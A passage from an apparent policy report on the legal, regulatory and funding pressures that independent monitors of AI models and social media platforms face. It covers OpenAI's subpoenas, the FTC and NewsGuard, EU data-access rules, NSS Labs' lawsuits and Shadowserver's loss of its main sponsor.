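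Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of the Musk case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that companies commonly use a sheriff to deliver subpoenas, and that OpenAI had only commented on how SB 53 fitted with other standards, not opposed it.

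OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was secretly paying its critics. But a request limited to money from Musk and messages with him or his staff would have answered that question. It is hard to see why OpenAI also needed Calvin's other messages about a state bill, or a one-person group's conversations with journalists.

Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, which was also subpoenaed, all denied receiving money from Musk. Gizmodo relays a report that the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin didn't exist. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the subpoenas too.

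California's governor signed SB 53 that autumn despite the subpoenas, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. It is unclear what the groups handed over, if anything. The groups reported harm including legal delays and insurers that refused to cover them. An insurer may treat a subpoena from a very rich company as a sign that a lawsuit will follow. A one-person nonprofit that can't get insurance has to publish at its own risk or keep quiet, even if nobody sues it.

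### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard audits chatbots, but its dispute with the US government is about its older business of rating news sites. Advertisers use the ratings to keep their ads off unreliable sites. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena. It contained 31 requests going back to January 2018, including some about NewsGuard's customers, methods and finances.

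In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson defends the agency's demand for information from NewsGuard. Competitors can break antitrust law if they agree to withhold business from someone, and the FTC suspected that advertisers and ad agencies were using shared lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate a boycott. Ferguson argued that the FTC had not singled NewsGuard out, because it had 17 such demands outstanding, including some to trade associations and other rating firms. FTC staff had also met NewsGuard at least ten times and narrowed their requests, and NewsGuard had not claimed that the investigation changed what it published.

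NewsGuard considers the investigation retaliation for ratings that some conservatives dislike. In November 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He says such statements only described his priorities for enforcing the law. The statements make it harder to believe that he approached the case with an open mind, but an official can dislike a company and still have good reason to investigate it.

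NewsGuard claimed that its legal costs exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the services under investigation. It had handed over 41,183 pages. A lawyer reading one page a minute at $400 an hour would take 686 hours and charge about $275,000, which is four years' budget for the $67,000-a-year watchdog in the earlier example. A small watchdog would have far fewer documents, but paying a lawyer to read even 5,000 pages would use up half its annual budget.

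The FTC's settlements with NewsGuard's potential customers may do more lasting harm. When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged, the FTC attached a condition that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 it settled with three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that these companies may no longer direct advertising money based on views about the truth of news reports or about journalistic standards, unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC (2026) presented the case as ending collusion between the largest agencies. It then dropped its demand for documents because the settlement had made them unnecessary.

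NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. A judge in Washington refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

The FTC has a reasonable concern if a few agencies control much of the market and all follow one blacklist. But a ban on considering accuracy goes further than a ban on collusion, since an agency could use ratings without coordinating with anyone. Losing large customers because of the ban could also weaken NewsGuard's chatbot audits, even if nobody disputes their results.

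Media Matters had more success against the FTC, which also investigated it. In August 2025 a judge in Washington blocked the investigation, calling it "a straightforward First Amendment violation", as Media Matters (2025) reported. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from the government. An appeals court kept the block in place, and the FTC later settled.

A Supreme Court decision in spring 2026 may also help future targets. Media Matters argued that the decision supports its right to challenge an FTC demand in court before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*). Without that right, a watchdog would face an unresolved demand until the agency acted.

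### Visa bans and deportation

In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions for foreigners who censor Americans. That December, the State Department told officials handling visas for skilled workers to look for experience in fact-checking, content moderation and similar work, and to pursue a refusal if they found it. On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. They were a former European commissioner, two leaders of a German group that helps victims of online abuse, the head of the Global Disinformation Index, and Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Ahmed lived in Washington as a permanent resident, and Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier.

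The government argues that foreign officials use fines and threats to make American platforms remove speech that is legal in the United States, and that the country may exclude people who help those officials. Earlier that month, the European Commission had fined X about $140 million under its platform transparency rules. Government lawyers told a court that a person who merely advocates content moderation, without ties to a foreign government, has nothing to fear.

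The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy in March 2026. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or made plans to leave the country. In July a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026), he accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who coerce American platforms, but found that the government had not linked the researchers and nonprofit leaders it targeted to any use of foreign state power. He concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it punished people for wanting more moderation but not for wanting less.

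The ruling did not decide any individual's case, and Ahmed lost his own on 8 September 2026. The judge wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without the power to hear them (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). She probably meant a July decision that a pro-Palestinian activist's case belonged in immigration court (Sundaram, *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*, 2026). She left Ahmed's protection from detention in place for five business days so he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it.

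Ahmed's case is close to AI monitoring because CCDH also studies what AI models produce. In 2026 it reported that Grok had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children (CCDH's *We will not be silenced*, 2026). An official who regards fact-checking as censorship could easily see a study of chatbots and false news the same way. At a three-person watchdog with one foreign researcher, a single visa decision could remove a third of the staff.

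### Protection available now

Media liability insurance is usually the first thing to buy. It typically covers defamation and similar claims over published work, including legal fees. A watchdog should buy it before its first contentious report, since insurers commonly exclude disputes that the customer already knew about. It should also ask whether the policy covers subpoenas, government investigations, breach of contract and lawsuits abroad, because a basic policy may not. The watchdog pays the excess itself, and an excess of $25,000 would take more than a third of a $67,000 budget.

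Some nonprofits defend researchers for free. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, represents NewsGuard (FIRE, 2026), and lawyers from the Knight Institute and Protect Democracy represent the research coalition. These groups can take only a few cases and tend to choose those that involve a constitutional principle. They may be less interested in a contract dispute over a closed API account, and the First Amendment generally doesn't limit what a private company does with its own accounts. A watchdog should find a lawyer before it needs one, so that it doesn't have to spend the two weeks it has to answer a subpoena looking for one.

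A small project can also join a larger organisation. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that takes legal responsibility for a project and handles its money, often including staff contracts and insurance. A university can offer its own lawyers and a tradition of academic freedom. But the host also becomes a target, and it may withdraw a report rather than defend it. Universities also depend on government money, which makes them vulnerable to political pressure. The watchdog and its host should agree in writing who decides what to publish, who pays for a lawsuit, and who keeps the data if the arrangement ends.

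A lawyer can check a report before publication, mostly for claims that go beyond the evidence, such as guesses about why a company changed its model. Ten hours at $400 an hour would cost $4,000, which is too much for every weekly update but sensible for a serious accusation.

The watchdog can also show the company its findings before it publishes them, and allow perhaps five working days for a reply, or only hours if the finding concerns an election that week. The company may point out a real mistake, and a record of the exchange makes it harder to prove actual malice. But the company could also use the time to change the model, close the watchdog's account or ask a court to stop the report, as the security firm CrowdStrike did when it sued the testing lab NSS Labs. So the watchdog should finish its tests and store copies of every answer before it contacts the company.

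## What happened to outside monitors of social media?

Between 2021 and 2024, social media companies ended much of the outside monitoring of their platforms, usually by closing researchers' accounts, shutting down tools they used, or charging for data that had been free. Lawsuits, such as those X filed against its critics, were rare. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to some of this data, and that right will extend to ChatGPT in January 2027. The right has helped some researchers study public posts, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved a request for a platform's internal data.

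### Two projects that relied on volunteers

Facebook shows each user a different mix of posts and ads, so researchers can't learn what other people see by looking at their own screens. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory therefore asked more than 6,500 volunteers to install a browser plug-in that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them, according to *Facebook disabled NYU researchers' accounts over alleged terms violation* (2021). The project began in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, and studied how political advertisers targeted different audiences.

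Facebook warned the researchers about their methods that October. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to the platform, which effectively ended the project. Clark (2021) explained Facebook's decision in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, writing that the researchers had broken the terms of service by scraping data and that Facebook had to protect people's privacy under an FTC order. The researchers suspected another motive. According to Gizmodo, they said Facebook acted hours after learning they would also study its role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

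AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studies automated systems, used a similar method on Instagram, which Facebook also owns. In March 2020 it released a browser add-on that copied volunteers' newsfeeds to work out which posts Instagram placed first. More than 1,500 people downloaded the add-on, according to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram pushed users to show bare skin in their pictures and gave preference to right-wing content.

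Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Instagram's terms, and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and closed the project on 13 July 2021. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had made no such threat and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. Facebook never had to prove in court that either project had done anything wrong.

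### How good was the privacy argument?

Facebook had good reason to worry about academics with data-collecting software. In 2014 a researcher at the University of Cambridge used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also gathered information about their friends, and data on up to 87 million people reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over its privacy failures, and its spokesman cited the fine when he defended the action against the New York researchers.

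The comparison is partly fair, because a company can't easily tell an honest academic from a dishonest one, and a browser plug-in can often read far more than its makers promise to collect. An update could also change what the plug-in collects without the volunteers noticing.

The evidence about the Ad Observatory itself was much weaker. The people whose data it collected without consent were advertisers, whose ads were public and already in Facebook's own archive, as Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is Eager to Be the Arbiter of Truth About Itself* points out. *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (Vincent, 2021) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the plug-in's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". Clark's post also made it seem that Facebook had no choice, as WIRED's *Facebook’s Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn’t Hold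 Up* notes. The FTC publicly corrected the company, with an official writing that the agency's order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

Privacy was a better objection to the Instagram project, because a volunteer's newsfeed contains posts by friends who had not agreed to take part. An independent audit of what the add-on collected and stored could have settled much of that dispute.

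Facebook says it had offered the New York researchers the data they wanted in a form that protected privacy. But researchers who accept such an offer have to trust the company to supply complete data. In September 2021 Facebook apologised to another group of academics for giving them a data set that left out about half of its US users.

### CrowdTangle and Twitter's API

CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and researchers used it to spot false stories early. It was never complete, and AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* criticised Facebook for weakening it well before it closed. Meta shut it down in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election.

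Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library. The company defends the change in Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a copy of a *WIRED* article from July 2026, arguing that CrowdTangle covered only a fraction of its public data, while the new library also includes Threads and WhatsApp Channels. That may well be true, but fewer people can use the library. Researchers have to apply, and Meta describes it as open to qualified nonprofit researchers, including journalists. A commercial newspaper or a start-up would probably not qualify. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok may have imposed burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

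Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers had been able to collect up to 10 million posts a month. Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, said scammers and bots were abusing free access. X's new Pro tier cost $5,000 a month and allowed a million posts. A year of Pro would cost $60,000, nearly all of the example watchdog's $67,000 budget, for a tenth of the data that academics used to get free.

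All this research depended on access that the companies could withdraw. The researchers in the two volunteer projects had built their own tools, so Facebook needed a reason to stop them and cited privacy and its terms of service. Meta and Twitter needed little justification when they withdrew their own products. AI companies could withdraw free credits or log probabilities just as easily.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

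Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, lets researchers obtain data from platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning that at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. They must also be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure.

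Article 40 offers two routes to data:

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that any user can see | Users' recommendation histories, internal documents |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Who may apply | Qualified researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a non-commercial research organisation |

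People disagree about whether nonprofits can use the second route. Bruns (2026) writes in conference notes that only academic institutions can, but AlgorithmWatch has applied as a nonprofit. The law covers organisations whose main aim is scientific research, so a nonprofit watchdog with a serious research programme has a reasonable case. A company such as NewsGuard or AI Stupid Level would struggle to meet either route's rule on commercial interests.

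The steps for getting internal data are much slower than opening an API account:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides, normally within 80 working days. This is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A regulator elsewhere can only give an opinion.
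3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't hold the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The two sides can try mediation.
5. The researcher receives access. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish regulator can end it later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

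### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, including €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes a partly redacted copy of the decision that US lawmakers released. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 percent. Three employees handled the applications part-time. X gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions but repeatedly took more than a month to reply to theirs.

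X refused to give researchers data that it would sell to anyone for $5,000 a month, so it could hardly argue that the data was too sensitive to share.

The Commission's reasoning will matter to other platforms too. It decided that researchers should not have to pay for public data, belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that X may not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from scraping public data. Researchers don't need permission beforehand, although X may still block a scraper until the person running it shows that they qualify. Under this reading, Facebook's main contractual objection to the volunteer projects would be much weaker today, at least for the public material those projects collected.

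X appealed in February 2026. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that in mid-July the Commission accepted X's corrective plan. X promised free data, faster decisions and fewer restrictions on scraping, and it has six months to deliver them. By then, researchers had waited almost three years for data that a rule was supposed to give them "without undue delay".

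### How many requests succeed?

Researchers applying for access to public data have had mixed results. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers. Most of those who had applied had been refused or had heard nothing. Acceptance rates have since risen at some companies. TikTok and YouTube each reported accepting about a third of applications in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2025, TikTok accepted 76 percent and YouTube 61 percent.

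By July 2026, the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German project, had independently tracked 46 applications, of which platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok approved 11 of 13, while X rejected 11 of 23. The project's coordinator thinks the true rejection rate is higher, because researchers choose whether to report their cases. Platforms decide most applications within one or two months, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition*. That wait is tolerable for a long study but not for a monitor that wants to cover an election campaign already under way.

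Approved researchers still face limits. TikTok allows them 1,000 API requests a day. It says this yields up to 100,000 video and comment records, but a researcher at Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, said such caps can make large studies impossible. Some contracts also limit what researchers may do with the data. TikTok's terms restrict disclosing aggregated data, and X's prohibit monitoring "sensitive events", both of which a researcher who studies elections would need to do.

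Researchers can win access to platform data in court, but it takes a long time. Democracy Reporting International asked X for data in April 2024 to study the debate before Germany's next federal election. X refused in November, and the group sued in February 2025, the month of the election. The court ruled that X should have granted access. X later refused to give the group data on Hungary's election, so the group sued again. A Berlin court told it to sue in Ireland instead, but the group won on appeal.

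Researchers have had even less success with internal data. Regulators had received 49 applications for access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had still approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The rules were less than a year old then, so this does not yet prove that they have failed.

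One refusal shows how demanding the process is. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their team of three from two Dutch universities tried to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the new system, and the team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven conditions. In its view, they had not even proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

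Goanta and Iamnitchi largely accept the criticism. They had written the application like a bid for a research grant, when they should have treated it as a legal case. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A three-person watchdog has none of these, so it would probably need to partner with a university.

### What researchers can demand from ChatGPT

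ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules in its own right. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Peers's guide *Digital Services Act* (2026), updated on 18 October, lists no later designations, so ChatGPT was still the only designated chatbot at that date. Some AI features, such as Grok on X and the AI Overviews above Google's search results, also fall under the Act because they are part of a designated service.

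It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission chose the search-engine category because ChatGPT can search the web, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of that function in the EU. But many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The designation seems to exclude the models OpenAI sells through its API, which the EU's AI Act regulates separately.

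The right to public data may give researchers little data from ChatGPT, because conversations are private unless a user shares them. However, it could protect researchers from OpenAI's ban on collecting ChatGPT's answers by script. If an answer that anyone could get by asking counts as "publicly accessible", the Commission's reasoning about X suggests that OpenAI can't enforce the ban against qualified researchers who study risks in the EU. OpenAI could argue that an answer visible to only one user isn't public. Both readings are plausible, so a small watchdog would be unwise to rely on the first before a regulator confirms it.

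The right to internal data could be far more valuable. A vetted researcher could ask for the dates on which OpenAI changed the model, system prompt or filters behind ChatGPT, and watchdogs could then usually work out which version they had tested. Researchers could also ask how often ChatGPT refuses questions about an election, or which news sites it cites most. AlgorithmWatch has already made a similar request about Google's AI Overviews, asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI summary.

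But applicants have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company keeps. *The Great Data Standoff* (Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues) identifies this as a basic flaw. Platforms are supposed to help by publishing catalogues of their data, but Weller found the catalogues so far superficial. Each request must also concern a systemic risk. A study of chatbots' answers about elections should qualify, but a complaint that ChatGPT has become worse at writing software probably would not.

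### Why AI models are easier to test but harder to observe

Anyone can buy queries to a model, which gives AI watchdogs an advantage that social media monitors never had. The Ad Observatory could see what Facebook showed a pensioner in Ohio only by finding such a person and persuading them to install the plug-in. A model tester produces new evidence with every prompt. Ordinary test questions contain nobody's personal data, so Facebook's privacy argument has little force against routine API tests.

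But these tests don't show how people use chatbots. Suppose a watchdog finds that ChatGPT gets 5 percent of the watchdog's questions about voting wrong. The watchdog still doesn't know whether a thousand or ten million people ask such questions, how they word them, or whether they believe the answers. It also can't easily imitate a weeks-long conversation. Harmful posts on social media are often public, like the images Grok posted on X, but a chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of people without any outsider noticing.

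Volunteers could also donate their chat histories to researchers, since ChatGPT lets users download them. This would avoid the need for a browser add-on, which might lead to the same dispute over scraping that ended the Instagram project. Consent would be simpler too, because a chat usually has only one human participant. But people do write about their friends, patients and colleagues, and researchers would have to remove those details before sharing the data. The volunteers would also not be typical users, and people with the most troubling conversations would probably be the least willing to share them.

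## What happened to independent testers of security software and cars?

Independent testers of software and cars have fared differently. A university team with a contract worth about $69,000 exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. NSS Labs, a much larger company that tested security software, spent years in court against the makers of products it rated and closed in 2020. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that warns network owners about infected computers, nearly closed the same year after its main sponsor withdrew. Unlike most AI watchdogs, the Volkswagen researchers could compare their measurements with a legal limit, and regulators could force the company to explain the results.

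### The DeWitt clause

In 1982 David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues tested several databases and published the results. Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department head. Ellison may also have tried to get DeWitt fired, although *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* repeats this only as hearsay.

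Oracle then added a licence term that banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Other companies copied this "DeWitt clause", and it became standard in database licences, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) listed Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the companies that used it. Many researchers responded by withholding the names of the products they tested, which made their results almost useless to buyers.

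Database companies have a fair complaint about careless tests, but a company that can veto every result can also block the accurate ones. Dicken notes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that results depend on the workload, the amount of data, the settings and the cost, so a tester who chooses the wrong settings can make a good database look slow.

Some cloud providers have softened the clause by making it reciprocal. Amazon's terms, quoted in Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), let Amazon test its customers' products and publish the results, even if those customers' licences forbid it. Databricks adopted a similar rule in November 2021, after publishing a benchmark that made its product look much better than its rival Snowflake's (Small Datum, 2021). Snowflake replied with a better result of its own, which it said anyone could repeat for about $300. It then changed its terms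 too, according to Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*.

A reciprocal clause places no burden on a watchdog, which has no product for the company to test in return. However, the original clause had lasted almost forty years by then, and companies seem to have loosened it mainly so they could advertise against each other. Some still require consent. According to a reply on a Google developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, Google's terms require written permission to publish tests of its Cloud Spanner database. AI companies' API terms are less restrictive about publishing tests.

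### How NSS Labs made its money

NSS Labs, based in Austin, Texas, tested computer security products. It ran group tests of competing products at its own expense and sold the reports. Its 2017 report on "endpoint protection" (software that guards laptops and other devices) cost $2,500, or $750 for the results of a single product, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. NSS also ran private tests, in which a company paid it to examine one product and keep the results confidential.

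Most of NSS Labs' revenue came from the companies whose products it tested, according to a former employee quoted in Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). This created a conflict of interest, because NSS might favour its clients in the group tests, or companies might feel they had to buy a private test to avoid a bad public rating. The security company CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" organisation, but no public evidence shows that NSS sold ratings. CrowdStrike had paid for private tests and still got a very poor rating.

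NSS was unpopular with the companies it tested. In 2017 Business Insider's *$667 million startup Crowdstrike just lost an ugly public spat* reported that it had a reputation as "one of the most hated independent testing companies around". That could mean it was honest, its tests were poor, or both.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

CrowdStrike hired NSS in April 2016 to test its Falcon software privately. CrowdStrike complained about the quality of the work, including tests that treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then tested Falcon again. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a group test. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS got the software through a reseller.

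On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS from publishing the results, which NSS planned to present four days later at a major security conference. The judge refused on 13 February, and NSS published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th out of 13 products.

The ruling, U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, deals with several arguments that an AI company might also use against a watchdog:

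- **Confidentiality:** CrowdStrike argued that its contract for private tests also ruled out a public one. The judge was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information from the private tests.
- **Licence terms:** CrowdStrike's customers had agreed not to share Falcon or carry out "competitive analysis" on it. The judge saw no evidence that NSS knew about the reseller's contract. Any breach had also already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.
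- **Trade secrets:** NSS had used black-box testing and reported how well Falcon stopped attacks, but not how it worked.
- **Reputation:** CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public. NSS would suffer more from a delay, because security products change so quickly that old results soon lose their value.

The judge also considered the report to be in the public interest. He cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from reviewing a product.

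The decision is encouraging for AI watchdogs, but it has limits. The judge ruled on an emergency request before either side had presented its full evidence. NSS could also argue that it had never clicked to accept CrowdStrike's terms, whereas an AI company's API customers have accepted its terms. And the 2016 Act protects reviews by "an individual", so it may not cover a nonprofit or a start-up.

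In May 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike and retracted the result. NSS admitted that its test of Falcon was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the software's prevention features, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). In 2017 the judge had described the data as "likely true". The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot know how freely NSS made this admission. If the admission was accurate, buyers had relied on a bad result for more than two years. An AI watchdog could make the same mistake by testing a model with the wrong settings.

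### The dispute over a testing standard

By then NSS had started a lawsuit of its own. In May 2018, members of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry group that includes security companies and testers, adopted a standard under which testers give companies a test plan in advance. Symantec, one of the largest security companies, said it would not pay for private tests by anyone who didn't follow the standard.

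NSS refused to follow the standard. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO and the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law. NSS argued that companies could use the test plans to prepare their products for the exact attacks they would face. It also accused the defendants of organising a boycott and using licence terms to block independent tests.

AMTSO denied this and pointed out that an NSS employee had helped to write the standard, according to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*. AMTSO also argued that secretive or unfair tests forced companies to spend money on pleasing testers instead of improving their products. An ESET employee wrote that NSS had agreed in April 2017 to correct errors in its published results but had not publicly corrected them all.

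A company that knows the test questions can cheat, whether it makes antivirus software or language models. But NSS might have avoided the mistake with Falcon if it had agreed on the settings with CrowdStrike in advance. A tester can get most of this benefit by sharing the settings while keeping the attacks or prompts secret.

American law gives some standards bodies partial protection from antitrust claims, but only if no single group dominates them. The US Justice Department intervened on this narrow point in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019). It noted that AMTSO had admitted to having more security companies than testers among its members, and urged the judge not to assume that AMTSO qualified. AEF-1 avoids this particular problem because AI evaluators wrote it, rather than AI companies.

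In August 2019 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS's suit but allowed it to amend its complaint. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* explains that the standard was voluntary and that NSS was still testing without following it. NSS had also not shown how large a share of the market the companies controlled, or that ESET and AMTSO had joined any conspiracy. ESET had voted against the standard. The judge did not decide whether AMTSO qualified for the legal protection.

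NSS filed a new version in October but dropped the case on 3 December, the day before a reply was due, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs (2019) said it did so because AMTSO had become fairer and companies were cooperating more with testers. A shortage of money may have been another reason.

### Why NSS closed

NSS raised $16 million from venture capital firms in 2016. Its investors wanted growth, so NSS tried to sell a cloud service that continuously checked customers' defences, but few businesses bought it. Vikram Phatak, NSS's chief executive until 2018, later called bringing in these investors a mistake. He thought that a testing company should serve the businesses that buy security products, and that it was probably a poor fit for venture capital.

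In October 2019 the private equity firm Consecutive quietly bought NSS. A former employee told SearchSecurity that NSS had been running out of cash (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020). In April 2020 NSS received a government-backed pandemic loan of between $1 million and $2 million to keep its 47 employees, according to Lorek. On 15 October it told staff that it was closing that day, and gave them no severance pay.

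NSS blamed the pandemic for its closure. Its founder, Bob Walder, doubted this because its staff could test products remotely. Former employees also mentioned trouble at Consecutive, companies losing confidence in the tests, and the cost of an antitrust suit that some considered unwinnable. They did not know how much NSS had spent on lawyers, so their accounts don't establish that the lawsuits caused the closure. But NSS depended on revenue from the industry it was fighting in court, which made its other problems more dangerous.

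Phatak relaunched the company in 2025, this time owned by its senior staff. According to NSS Labs (2025), the company sells confidential tests, while a nonprofit, CyberRatings.org, publishes the public results. In November 2025 the nonprofit made all its reports free. The public now gets more than it did under the old paywall, but the conflict of interest remains because NSS still writes reports for the nonprofit and sells tests to security companies.

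### Shadowserver loses its main sponsor

Shadowserver's difficulties were not caused by an unwelcome finding. The nonprofit scans the internet every day for infected or badly protected computers and sends free reports to the people responsible for them. In early 2020 it served more than 4,600 network owners and 107 national teams that handle computer emergencies. The networking company Cisco paid for most of its American operation, lent it seven staff and housed its servers.

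At the end of February 2020, Cisco told Shadowserver it could no longer be its main funder. Shadowserver lost four of its seven staff immediately and was due to lose the other three on 26 May. It also had to move about 1,300 servers out of Cisco's building by that date. In its public appeal, *Read First*, Shadowserver asked for $400,000 by 31 March to pay for the move and another $1.7 million to keep running until the end of the year. Cisco did not explain its decision to Krebs on Security (2020), but said it supported Shadowserver's plan for an alliance of many funders, which Shadowserver had been only weeks from announcing.

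Shadowserver later got until 31 August to move, and several donors gave or pledged money. Craig Newmark, the founder of the advertising site Craigslist, and the nonprofit Internet Society each gave $400,000. The security company Trend Micro promised $600,000 over three years. The operator of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX promised $400,000 over four years, according to IPS News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*. In September, $500,000 from the antivirus company Avast brought the total to $2.1 million, according to Shadowserver's *Fundraising Update* (2020). If the multi-year pledges were paid in equal yearly amounts, these five donors provided about $1.6 million of that total.

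Since October 2022 Shadowserver has relied mainly on its alliance, whose partners pay $10,000 to $250,000 or more a year. Their membership renews automatically unless they give 60 days' notice. Shadowserver (2026) says it was serving more than 10,000 organisations by July 2026, including 201 national response teams.

The notice period is no longer than the warning Cisco gave, so Shadowserver's protection comes from having many partners. If it still needed $2.1 million a year, losing a partner that paid $250,000 would cost it about 12 percent of its budget, which would hurt but probably not close it.

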